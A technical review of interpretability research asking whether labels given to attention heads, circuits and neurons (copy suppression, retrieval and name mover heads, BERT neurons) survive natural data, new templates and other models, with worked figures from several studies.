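In the indirect-object task, L10H7 attends to the right name and makes the model less likely to output it, so the researchers who mapped the circuit for this task called it a "negative name mover head". On repeated random tokens, it attends to the token that came next the first time and lowers that token's logit. An induction head would raise that logit, hence the name "anti-induction head". *Copy Suppression* compared the two behaviours across heads in several models and found that heads strong in one tended to be strong in the other. L10H7 ranked highest on both.

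A head that works against the right answer seems a strange thing for training to produce. It makes more sense on natural data, where *Copy Suppression* describes a process in three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they favour "love".
2. L10H7 attends to the earlier occurrence of that token.
3. L10H7 lowers the token's logit, which leaves more probability for alternatives such as "war".

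Suppressing the copied token looks like a mistake in both artificial tasks because that token is the right answer, but in web text copying is often wrong. Removing L10H7's direct effect changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident.

To check this account, the researchers sampled from the 5% of completions in OpenWebText where L10H7 had the greatest effect. That 5% accounted for half of the head's total benefit to the model. A completion counted as copy suppression if a token from the context was among the model's ten most likely predictions before L10H7 acted, L10H7 gave that token its highest or second-highest attention, and the token was among the ten whose logits L10H7 lowered most. Of the sampled completions, 80% met all three conditions. In one case, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", the head suppressed another "Adobe"; the actual next word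 was "passwords".

A sample of the strongest cases could miss a second function that has small effects on many tokens. The researchers therefore also ran an ablation over the whole range of web text that removed everything the head does *except* copy suppression. Of the vectors that the head adds up, one per attended token, they kept only those whose token was among the 5% of context tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the others with averages. From each vector they kept, they retained only the part that lowers the logit of the attended token itself. They then compared the result with an ordinary mean ablation of the head's direct effect on the output:

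effect explained = 1 − (D_keep ÷ D_mean)

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and is zero if they are identical. D_keep is the average KL divergence between the intact model's predictions and its predictions when the head can only do copy suppression. D_mean is the same average when the head's direct effect is removed. The effect explained was 76.9%, so keeping only copy suppression disturbed the predictions about 23% as much as removing the head's direct effect. Restricting only which tokens the head reads from explained 95.2%, and restricting only what it writes explained 81.1%, so most of the unexplained effect comes from what the head writes.

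### What the other 23% leaves open

Part of the missing 23% is probably copy suppression that the ablation's overly strict definition excluded. When L10H7 attends to "prisons", for example, the token it suppresses most may be "prison", and the ablation discards that part of its output. In 42% of the cases where the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed but was not the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a variant of the attended one, such as a plural or a capitalised form.

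Other results suggest that 76.9% is too high. The filter on what the head reads is loose, since 5% of a thousand-token context still leaves 50 tokens. In a stricter test, the researchers recalculated the head's attention using only how strongly the model was predicting each token, and left the output alone. This explained 25% of the effect, or 61% once they included variants of each word and fitted a correction for every token in the vocabulary. *Copy Suppression* concludes that L10H7 clearly has other important functions, but also notes that in 39 of the 57 worst failures the head was attending mostly to a capitalised word, which suggests that the test missed copy suppression of names.

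The same ablation also explained over 50% of the effect for many of the other heads in the last three layers. L10H7 still scored highest, at 76.9%, but this is less impressive than it would be if the other heads had scored near zero.

KL divergence also counts every change to the predictions, whether it helps or hurts, whereas natural share is defined using the loss. Copy suppression accounts for 82% of L10H7's net effect on the loss, which is probably the best estimate of natural share for any head in a language model. But L10H7 makes the prediction worse almost as often as it makes it better, so many of its effects cancel out in the net figure. When the researchers counted the size of each change in loss and ignored its direction, copy suppression explained only 45% of the head's effect.

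Copy suppression therefore seems a good label for why the head is useful to GPT-2 small, but a weaker one for everything the head does. The label also doesn't cover when the head acts or how strongly, and *Copy Suppression* doesn't explain this either. A developer would need to know both to predict the head's behaviour on a particular text.

### How many heads have one role?

L10H7 may be unusual, given the estimate that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small are polysemantic. A finer breakdown of each head's top ten sparse features, in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, makes that estimate look less firm:

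| Top ten features of the head | Heads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All related | 14 | 9.7% |
| All related except one or two | 8 | 5.6% |
| In two clear groups | 4 | 2.8% |
| More varied | 118 | 81.9% |

If the eight heads with minor exceptions count as having one role, the estimate falls to 85%. The estimate also depends on how broadly the annotator groups features. For example, all ten features of head 5.10 respond to the topic of a passage and promote words related to it. The annotator counted the head as polysemantic because some topics were unrelated, but it could equally be a general "context" head.

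Features are ranked by the weights that connect them to a head, regardless of how often each feature is active. A head could suppress copying in 95% of the cases where it matters and still count as polysemantic because of the other 5%. Most heads in GPT-2 small may therefore have more than one function while some of them, like L10H7, have one main function.

One of the heads, 10.2, has two unrelated functions. Its features suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8" followed later by "Image 5/8", and that it helps predict the random-looking characters after "pic.twitter.com/". The researchers wrote a set of artificial prompts for each function and ablated every head in the layer in turn. Ablating head 10.2 raised the loss most on both sets. Someone who had tested only one function could have named the head for that function, with a good ablation result to support the label. Because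 the prompts were artificial, the experiment doesn't show how much either function contributes to what the head does in ordinary text.

A label can also be right but too coarse. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 both do induction. When only one token of an earlier sequence was repeated, head 5.5 put about 0.7 of its attention on the token that had followed it the first time, and head 5.1 put less than 0.3 there. When two or more tokens matched, head 5.1's attention to that token rose above 0.7. The researchers then took real text in which at least two tokens matched and replaced one so that only the last token still matched. Head 5.1's average attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's stayed at 0.43. A long string of repeated random tokens would not separate these heads well, because several tokens already match at almost every position in the repeat.

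Heads with the same label can also differ in the kind of text they work on. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, studied two induction heads in a small two-layer model. One was partly specialized for code, and ablating it most harmed the model's predictions on repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters.

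### Successor heads in ordinary text

*Successor Heads* tested attention heads on items from ordered lists, such as numbers, days, months and letters, rather than on running text. It used a model's weights to calculate what each head would output if it attended to a single item. A head passes the test for "Monday" if its output raises the score of "Tuesday" more than that of any other day. It is labelled a successor head if it passes for more than half of all items. Successor heads exist in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models.

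The researchers then examined the highest-scoring head in Pythia-1.4B on 128 random passages from the Pile. They mean-ablated its direct effect, selected the positions where this raised the loss, and divided the increase in loss by what the head seemed to be doing. Succession, such as promoting "15" after "14- and", accounted for 38.2%. About a third came from copying earlier tokens, promoting an item further along in the order than the next one, and completing acronyms, such as promoting "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (". The other 28.7% fitted none of their categories.

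Succession was this head's most common function but accounted for less than half of its benefit. The 38.2% figure may be too high, because a case counted as succession whenever the successor of one of the head's five most attended tokens came next in the text, and some of those cases may have been coincidences. It may also be too low, because "greater-than" cases, such as "third" after "first", could reasonably count as part of the same function. The head's weights favour later items in general over earlier ones. A label such as "promotes later items in a series" would cover more of the head's behaviour but be less precise. The 38.2% also leaves out every position where the head made the prediction worse, so it is not directly comparable with L10H7's 82%.

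### Retrieval heads

Retrieval heads get their label from the needle-in-a-haystack test, on which Wu and colleagues score each head by how much of the hidden sentence it copies:

retrieval score = needle tokens that the head copies ÷ tokens in the needle

This score rewards word-for-word copying. A head that finds the right passage so that the model can paraphrase it, or reason from it, may score nothing. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, therefore changed both the score and the data. They gave models 70 questions about long chat histories, each with the relevant passages marked, and measured how much attention each head paid to those passages from the tokens of the question:

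query-focused score = (1 ÷ number of question tokens) × sum of A(i, j), for i in the question and j in the relevant passages

The two methods pick fairly different heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, their top-32 lists share only 8 heads, and their top-64 lists share 32. When Zhang and colleagues ablated the 32 query-focused heads, which had been picked using realistic questions, the model failed the artificial needle test almost completely. Ablating the 32 original retrieval heads did much less damage, even though they had been picked using the needle test itself.

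Zhang and colleagues also used the heads to search a long chat history. They ranked its passages by how much attention the chosen heads gave each one from the question, and recorded how many of the relevant passages were at the top. Each set contained 16 heads, except in the row for all heads.

| Heads used for ranking | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random heads | 59.8% | 57.2% |
| All heads | 73.2% | 67.1% |
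| Original retrieval heads | 81.5% | 70.7% |
| Query-focused heads, chosen on the needle test | 83.4% | 79.7% |
| Query-focused heads, chosen on chat histories | 85.6% | 83.2% |

The fourth row separates the effects of the two changes. In Qwen, the new score added 9 percentage points on the same artificial test, and the realistic questions added another 3.5. In Llama, each change added about 2. A good part of the problem with the original label therefore came from assuming that retrieving means copying, and replacing the haystack with natural data would not have fixed that by itself.

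This comparison favours the query-focused heads, because both their score and the ranking depend on attention from the question to the passages. It shows which heads respond to relevant passages, but not which ones the model relies on for its answer. The ablation on the needle test is better evidence of this reliance, but it again uses an artificial task.

### Different heads at different tokens

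Any fixed list of retrieval heads describes an average over many tokens. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* recorded which heads were copying from the needle at each token a model generated. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads were active at a time, but 238 were active at least once. The sets of heads active at consecutive tokens had a Jaccard similarity (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either) of 0.28. The similarity between the active heads and a fixed list of the top 20 was 0.35.

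A fixed list of 100 heads seems to have included most of the active heads, although the similarity fell to 0.12 and the paper takes this as a sign that even long lists miss most of them. If all 13 active heads were on a list of 100, the similarity would be only 13 ÷ 100, or 0.13. Assuming that both averages cover the same tokens, a similarity of 0.12 means that about 12 of the 13 were on the list. The same calculation for the top 20 gives eight or nine of the 13. Most copying at any moment thus seems to come from a changing selection of heads within a pool of about a tenth of the model's heads.

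The model still depends on the particular heads that are copying at each token. At each token, the researchers ran the model once to see which heads were copying, ablated exactly those heads, and ran it again. Accuracy on the needle test collapsed, but it fell much less when they ablated the same number of heads from the top of the fixed list. In another experiment, as they ablated more of the active heads, several heads from the fixed top 20 began copying in their place (self-repair), but accuracy still fell from 100% to zero by the time 20 heads were ablated. The comparison with the fixed list slightly favours the active heads, because the researchers chose them after seeing which heads had copied the token the model was about to produce.

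The pattern was similar for questions that require combining facts from several passages, using a score based on attention to those facts. Tracking the active heads had mixed practical benefits. In one experiment, five heads determined which parts of the context a model could see. Choosing these heads afresh during generation raised Llama-3.1-8B's score for overlap with the right answer from 0.51 to 0.56. In three other models the gain was less than 0.02, and in the smaller Llama-3.2-3B a fixed list did better, scoring 0.54 against 0.50.

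### Compressing and retraining models by label

Some engineers already use these labels to decide which parts of a model to keep. A language model stores information about every earlier token for its attention heads to read. This store, the KV cache, takes up a lot of memory in long conversations. Compression methods shrink it by discarding older tokens, sometimes only for heads that don't seem to need them. Wu and colleagues argue that some of these methods make models less factual because they discard information the retrieval heads need.

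Protecting the heads with the highest retrieval scores when compressing a model is sensible, but the choice of list matters. A list of 20 would leave out about a third of the heads that copy at a typical token in Llama-3.1-8B, and *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* warns that compression based on average importance may discard heads that are rarely active but essential when they are. A list based on copying would also omit most of the top query-focused heads. If the compressed model has to answer questions about documents, it would be safer to use similar questions to select the heads, protect more of them than seems necessary, and then test the compressed model on the real task. Wu and colleagues found that the same retrieval heads stayed active after developers trained a base model further for longer contexts or for chat, so a list may not need rebuilding from scratch for each version.

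Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, used the label to retrain models. They collected answers to ordinary chat prompts from a model, and more answers from a copy of it with its retrieval heads ablated. They then trained the model to prefer the intact version's answers. As controls, they repeated the procedure with equally many heads chosen at random from the whole model, and with equally many chosen from outside the retrieval heads. These are the changes in score on a benchmark of long-context tasks, with inputs of 128,000 tokens:

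| Heads ablated to produce the worse answers | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval heads | +2.28 | +0.89 |
| Heads other than retrieval heads | +0.79 | +0.75 |
| Random heads | +0.64 | +1.13 |

In Llama the label was clearly useful, though ablating non-retrieval heads also gave about a third of the gain. In Qwen the label made no real difference at this length, and random heads did slightly better. With shorter inputs, training against random heads made Qwen worse, while training against retrieval heads still helped a little. Ma and Okazaki suggest that retrieval is concentrated in fewer heads in Llama, so ablating them does more damage, whereas in Qwen the remaining heads make up for the loss. That would mean the labelled heads in Qwen have lower coverage, in the sense used earlier. This explanation is plausible, but the study covered only four models, too few to establish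 a general rule.

Llama's biggest relative gains were in citing sources, where its score rose from 3.09 to 5.25, and in ranking passages by relevance, where it rose from 13.73 to 18.16. Its score on synthetic recall, the category closest to the needle test, was already 95 and barely changed. The training prompts averaged only 64 tokens, so the ablated model had no long document to search when it gave its worse answers. The heads must have been doing something useful in short conversations too, perhaps copying details from the prompt, which one would not expect from the needle test. Ma and Okazaki name the artificial detection task as a limitation and suggest that finding the heads with real data could improve the method.

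## Does a circuit found with one prompt template hold for other wordings?

Some labels describe a head's place in a circuit. For example, a name mover head relies on earlier heads to direct its attention to the right name. Researchers usually find a circuit using a few sentence templates. In the circuit they have studied most, the same heads remained important when the wording changed slightly. But the connections between components can differ a great deal from one template to another, and researchers disagree about how much of that difference comes from the model and how much from the methods for finding and scoring circuits.

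### The indirect object circuit

The best-known example is the circuit for indirect object identification that Wang and colleagues mapped in GPT-2 small in 2022. It contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", it works roughly like this:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat. Induction heads send the same signal by another route, with the help of previous-token heads.
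2. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John". Their output steers the name mover heads away from both occurrences of that name.
3. The name mover heads therefore attend mostly to "Mary", and copy it into the prediction.

The other two classes are the negative name movers, which make the correct answer less likely, and the backup name movers, which take over when a researcher ablates the regular ones.

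Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output. They replaced the signal from one head to a later part of the model with the signal it sends when the sentence has three unrelated names, and measured how far this reduced the model's preference for the correct name. The label "name mover" is supported by what these heads output as well as by their attention patterns. Wang and colleagues calculated what each name mover would output if it attended entirely to a single name, and that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head.

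In all 15 templates, however, two people appear and then one gives something to the other. Wang and colleagues' evidence for the circuit comes from such sentences.

### Comparing two circuits

One way to compare circuits is to measure how many connections they share, usually with the Jaccard index, which the last section used for sets of heads. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 70, they have 130 distinct connections in total, so the index is 70 ÷ 130, or 0.54. If they share 50, it is 50 ÷ 150, or 0.33. Circuits that share most of their connections can therefore have an index that looks low. For comparison, two random circuits that each contained 5% of a model's connections would score about 0.03.

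The other way is to test whether a circuit found with one set of prompts reproduces the model's behaviour on another. Faithfulness measures this:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) ÷ (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. The experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit to measure m(circuit), and the whole model to measure m(nothing). A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model. Scores above 1 are possible but are also a bad sign, because a circuit that does the task better than the model does not describe the model well.

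### The same heads with an extra sentence

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, chose new wordings on which the indirect object circuit ought to fail. The procedure that Wang and colleagues attributed to it is to remove the repeated name and output the other one. So Nainani and colleagues inserted "Mary was happy" before the final clause, which means that both names occur twice. In a second variant they also added "Mary sat on a bench", so that the right answer is the name that occurs most often. They scored the model and the 2022 circuit by the difference between the two names' logits, and calculated faithfulness as a simple ratio of the two:

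| Prompts | Full model | 2022 circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Right name occurs twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Right name occurs three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit did much better than it should have because of how it was tested. To evaluate a circuit, researchers ablate every connection outside it. In the 2022 circuit, only the signal from the second "John" reaches the duplicate-token heads, because no other word mattered there on the original prompts. The ablation therefore singled out "John" as the name to avoid. In the full model, several of these heads respond about equally to both repeated names, and the model is less confident in the answer.

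Nainani and colleagues then looked for the circuits that the model uses on the new prompts. These circuits had the same 26 heads as the original, but each extra mention of Mary added 10 connections to the original 110. The overlap with the original was therefore 110 ÷ 120, or 0.92, for the variant with one extra mention and 110 ÷ 130, or 0.85, for the variant with two. The faithfulness of the new circuits was 0.77 and 0.79.

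Some of this overlap follows from the method, since they built the new circuits by adding connections to the old one. But they also repeated the search for important heads and found no new name movers, which is fairly good evidence that the heads keep their roles when a sentence or two is added to the same template. The description of the whole procedure as "remove the repeated name" holds up less well, because it can't explain how GPT-2 small still ranks the right name higher about 89% of the time when both names occur twice. Word order seems to be part of the explanation, since the model does better when the right name comes first in the prompt, and one previous-token head attends mainly to whichever name came first.

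### Templates that share few connections

Larger changes of wording give less reassuring results. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) studied subject-verb agreement, where the model should choose a singular or plural verb to match the subject. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts from 15 sentence patterns. They scored every connection by its contribution when the subject changes number, and kept enough of the top ones to bring the circuits, on average, within 0.2 of perfect faithfulness. In GPT-2 small, the patterns fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group but sharing almost no connections across groups. Templates also affected the circuits for indirect object identification and for a task about comparing years, in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

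Wu and colleagues examined one pair of prompts more closely. "The senators like to watch television shows and" calls for a plural verb, and its circuit has 712 connections. "The teachers the parent" calls for a singular verb, and its circuit has 754. They share 164 of 1,302 connections, a Jaccard index of 0.126. Wu and colleagues then ran each prompt with the other's circuit, and scored the result by the probability of the right verb forms minus that of the wrong ones:

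| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like to watch…" | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

The swap worked reasonably well in one direction and failed in the other. Wu and colleagues take the negative score to mean that the circuit pushed the model towards the wrong verb. It might also mean that the borrowed circuit had no effect, because in this test everything outside the circuit keeps the values it had for "The teachers the parents", which calls for a plural verb.

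These sentence patterns are different grammatical constructions, not paraphrases. In "The teachers the parent", the verb agrees with the nearest noun, so a model could choose the right verb form with a very simple rule. In the sentence about senators, the model has to ignore a nearer noun, "shows". It would not be surprising if a model handled the two constructions differently.

A test on Python code comes closer to changing only the surrounding text. The model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, whether the string is in a print statement or an error message. In two ordinary models, circuits from different templates had an average Jaccard index of about 0.37, so they shared a little over half their connections. The overlap was no higher in sparse models, in which training sets most weights to zero. Their Jaccard index was 0.21 to 0.34, although Wu and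 colleagues had hoped that these models would use the same circuit for every template.

Wu and colleagues conclude that nobody may ever find a comprehensive circuit for a task, because the number of possible templates is unlimited. But they base this mainly on low overlap between circuits, which doesn't by itself show that the circuits work differently.

### Testing a circuit on other variants

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this directly, by swapping circuits on a much larger scale. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, the syntax or the vocabulary. For each variant they found a circuit with 600 prompts, keeping the top 5% of the model's connections, and tested it on 200 others. They then ran it on related variants. A transfer counted as a failure if the borrowed circuit was less faithful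 than the variant's own circuit by more than random variation would explain. They compared 136 pairs of variants in GPT-2 small and two models with seven and eight billion parameters:

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
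| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Three quarters of the pairs come from entity binding, the task of keeping track of which object is in which box, so the totals mostly reflect that task. In one large failure on this task, a circuit's faithfulness fell from 0.93 on questions about the first of eight objects to 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Rai and colleagues had found that circuit in Qwen2.5-7B using questions about the first object. The circuits for continuing a repeated sequence always transferred.

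For indirect objects, only three of 21 pairs transferred both ways, none of them in GPT-2 small. Some of the prompt variants change more than the wording. One adds a third person, and GPT-2 small gets only 61% of those prompts right, which leaves less behaviour for a circuit to explain. Another is passive ("John was given drink by"), so the missing name belongs to the giver and is not an indirect object. A failure to transfer may therefore show that people have grouped different tasks under one name.

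The rule for counting failures could also have missed some, because it counts a borrowed circuit as a failure if it scores too low but not if it scores too high. The 2022 circuit would therefore probably have passed on Nainani and colleagues' prompts, where its high score came from the way they had to test it.

Overlap between circuits was a poor guide to transfer. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.45 for those that transferred neither way. Wu and colleagues propose using the similarity of circuits across templates to judge how far to trust an intervention, but these medians suggest that similarity is weak evidence. Running the circuit on the new prompts is more informative.

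Finding one circuit from many templates at once doesn't solve the problem either. Rai and colleagues made a dataset that was half addition and half entity binding, and looked for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. This combined circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as good as the circuits found for each task alone. Those separate circuits failed almost completely on each other's task. Of the combined circuit's connections, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the one for addition and 55% only in the one for entity binding. A circuit can therefore be faithful on a mixed set of prompts while combining several mechanisms, and this could be true of any circuit that researchers find by averaging over templates.

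### How much of the difference comes from the method?

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that circuits with different connections can do exactly the same thing. In their main task, which tests copying, a model sees five random words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and has to supply the target. They varied only how common the words were in the training data. They searched for a circuit three times under each of five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave them 75 circuits.

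The circuits for rare and common words had different connections. But connections found only in the circuit for one band of word frequency also helped with words from the other bands. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within the same band also gave different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues think that a model has several equivalent routes, and that the search picks among them partly by chance. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement suggested the same.

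To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models on a task with two rules, one that required copying from the prompt and one that required recalling a memorised answer. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference in those six.

This is a good reason not to infer different mechanisms from low overlap, and it weakens the argument from subject-verb agreement. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the subject-verb agreement result, since Wu and colleagues mostly found similar circuits for prompts from the same template. But except for the pair in the table, their evidence doesn't show whether the different circuits are interchangeable.

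The objection has less force against Rai and colleagues, who swapped the circuits and found that most pairs failed in at least one direction. Bayat Makou and colleagues also criticize the search method Rai and colleagues used. In their own larger models, it found circuits that recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, against 79% to 99% for a slower method that removes connections one at a time. That may not matter much here, because the circuit for the first of eight objects scored 0.93 on its own variant. The two studies could easily both be right, because they varied different things. Replacing common words with rare ones keeps a prompt's structure the same, while using a new template changes it.

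Results also depend on whether researchers compare components or connections. Some researchers test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of its components, and others keep only the connections that the search selected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the first method can raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) reports that the measured overlap between circuits varies too. Sheng and Fu trained models to predict steps in short proofs, and compared circuits from an ordinary model and a sparse one. The overlap was low, sometimes close to what chance would give, when they compared groups of connections, but high when they compared each circuit's top ten attention heads. The overlap in heads fell sharply when they broke ties between equally ranked heads at random. Although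 they compared models rather than templates, their result suggests one reason why Nainani and colleagues, who started from heads, found much more stability than Wu and colleagues, who counted connections.

Even the number of circuits can depend on the threshold for counting two circuits as the same. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) divided addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each number, and ranked the connections of Gemma-2-2B by importance for each type. It treated types as sharing a circuit if the correlation between their rankings was above a threshold. A threshold of 0.4 gave one family of circuits, and 0.6 gave about five. The families weren't arbitrary, though. Problems with the longer number first were in a different family from those with it second, and swapping the two numbers sometimes changed the model's accuracy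 by more than 20 points.

A head can also keep its role while its internal signals change. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite 2026 work by Franco and others that found the same name mover head can carry entirely different internal signals for different templates. The label "name mover" would then hold across wordings, but a monitor trained to read the head's signal on one template might fail on another.

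### The expected attention pattern in other models

Researchers often apply a label from one model to heads in another model that have the same attention pattern. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested how well this works on four tasks and three models with about a billion active parameters each. For each task, Xu selected heads by where they attend, ablated them as a group, and compared the damage with a matched-random control. Xu defined a "name mover" as a head that, at the end of the prompt, attends more to the right name than to the wrong one. Unlike Wang and colleagues, Xu did not require the head to copy anything.

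These are the changes in accuracy on indirect object identification, in percentage points. The random controls show the mean and standard deviation of ten draws.

| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| "Name movers" | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Random control for "name movers" | +2.7 ± 4.0 | −9.6 ± 8.8 | −0.5 ± 5.1 |
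| "S-inhibition heads" | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Random control for "S-inhibition heads" | −4.4 ± 7.3 | −6.6 ± 9.3 | −10.6 ± 13.5 |

A different kind of head mattered most in each model. In Pythia 1B, ablating the "name movers" raised accuracy by 7 points, while ablating the previous-token heads cut it by 82 points. The 7-point rise is only about one standard deviation above the effect of ablating random heads, so the safe conclusion is that ablating the "name movers" did not lower accuracy. In OLMo, the effect of ablating them is also within one standard deviation of the random-head control. It clearly differs from the control only in OLMoE.

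Xu's ten-draw results don't include the previous-token heads, so the spread of the control for the 82-point drop is unknown. But the drop probably isn't general damage, because ablating the same kind of head in Pythia 1B had no effect on the year-comparison task and lowered the score by 6 points on a task about which person lives in which city.

The "name movers" in Pythia 1B also matter. When Xu ablated them together with the "S-inhibition heads", accuracy fell by 53 points instead of 33, and on average the model came to prefer the wrong name. The model seems to have more than one route to the answer, so ablating only one group of heads hides that group's contribution, as self-repair does. Accuracy can also miss an effect. In OLMoE, ablating the "S-inhibition heads" left accuracy unchanged but reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one from 3.95 to 0.95 logits.

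Attention patterns are most clearly misleading in the task about people and cities. In Pythia 1B, Xu ablated the five heads that attended most to the right city, and accuracy rose from 49% to 86%. Four of the five attended mainly to the first token of the prompt. They also attended to the wrong city almost as much as to the right one. Labelling these heads by their attention pattern would have suggested that they helped with the task, when they were lowering the model's accuracy.

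Xu concludes that asking for "the circuit" for a capability makes little sense across models of this size. The results do show that a similar attention pattern is not enough to justify giving a head in one model the same label as a head in another. They are weaker evidence about wording, because Xu used a single template for the indirect object task in all three models. A different template might have changed which heads ranked highest.

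GPT-2 small was not among the three models because Xu found that it couldn't do the task, preferring the right name on only 57% of prompts. Wang and colleagues reported 99.3%, Rai and colleagues reported about 99% for both orders of the names, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7%. Stricter and looser definitions of a right answer may explain part of the disagreement, but they can't explain the 57%, which looks like an outlier. This discrepancy doesn't affect the results for the other three models.

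### Reworded templates and natural data

The heads of the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small still contribute to the behaviour when the wording differs slightly from the prompts used to find them. It is much less certain that the exact connections and the step-by-step account of the computation also hold. A developer who wants to edit or switch off a circuit should therefore test the change on every kind of wording that matters, rather than rely on the circuit's faithfulness on the original prompts.

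Passing such a test would still not show that a label holds on natural data. The variants in these studies are also templates, which researchers fill with single-token names and cut off where one of two names is likely to come next. In ordinary text, writers refer to people as "she" or "the manager" as often as "Mary", and someone may give a drink to a person the text hasn't mentioned. Even on the templates, GPT-2 small gives the right name an average probability of only 49%, and on about 41% of Xu's prompts OLMoE gives some other word or punctuation mark a higher probability than either name. Comparing the logits of the two names leaves out these other continuations.

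None of these studies measured what the name mover heads do in the rest of a web page, so it is unknown how much of their behavior on natural text is copying names. Finding out would take a survey like the one researchers carried out for L10H7.

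## Do neuron and feature labels depend on the dataset that produced them?

Neuron and sparse feature labels usually come from natural data, unlike attention head labels, which mostly came from diagnostic tasks. Neuron and feature labels can still change when a researcher swaps one collection of ordinary text or photographs for another.

Researchers usually label a unit by its strongest activations. They run a large dataset through the model, rank the inputs by how strongly each one activates the neuron or feature, read the top ten or twenty, and name what those inputs have in common. A model can have millions of sparse features, so a language model usually reads the inputs and writes the labels. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes this as still the dominant approach.

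### The interpretability illusion

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried the method on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. BERT's last layer summarises a sentence in 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as a neuron. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four datasets: questions from the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels.

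On the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to be about songs, because the questions that activated it most asked what a song meant. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the sentences that activated it most began with a date and described an event. In the novels, the top sentences were about characters taking something out of a pocket or briefcase.

To find out how common this was, annotators looked at sentences in sets of ten. Some sets held the strongest sentences for a neuron, some the strongest for a randomly chosen direction, and some were random draws. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from but not which kind of set they were reading. Two people judged each set:

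| Sentences in the set | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random draw | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The patterns were therefore mostly real, although some annotators found almost three times as many as others. But they differed between datasets, and a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four. That average may be based on only a few neurons, since the study had 25 sets of neuron sentences, with five to eight from each dataset.

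Random directions in BERT yielded clear patterns as often as the neurons did, although there was no reason to think these directions represented anything. A clear pattern in the top ten is therefore weak evidence that a unit represents something.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion by distinguishing three ways in which a model might arrange a concept among its activations:

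- A global concept has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving along it leads to more sentences with the concept.
- A dataset-level concept also has a direction, but the direction is only meaningful in the region where that dataset's sentences lie.
- A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences. No direction leads to steadily more of it.

BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to be neighbours and to resemble one another, whatever the direction represents. The four datasets lie in different regions, and a simple linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. The furthest sentences in each dataset therefore come from a different region and resemble one another in a different way.

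A few unusual sentences also recurred across many neurons. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the most unusual 1% of Quora questions filled 48% of all top-ten places. The illusion persisted when the researchers left these questions out.

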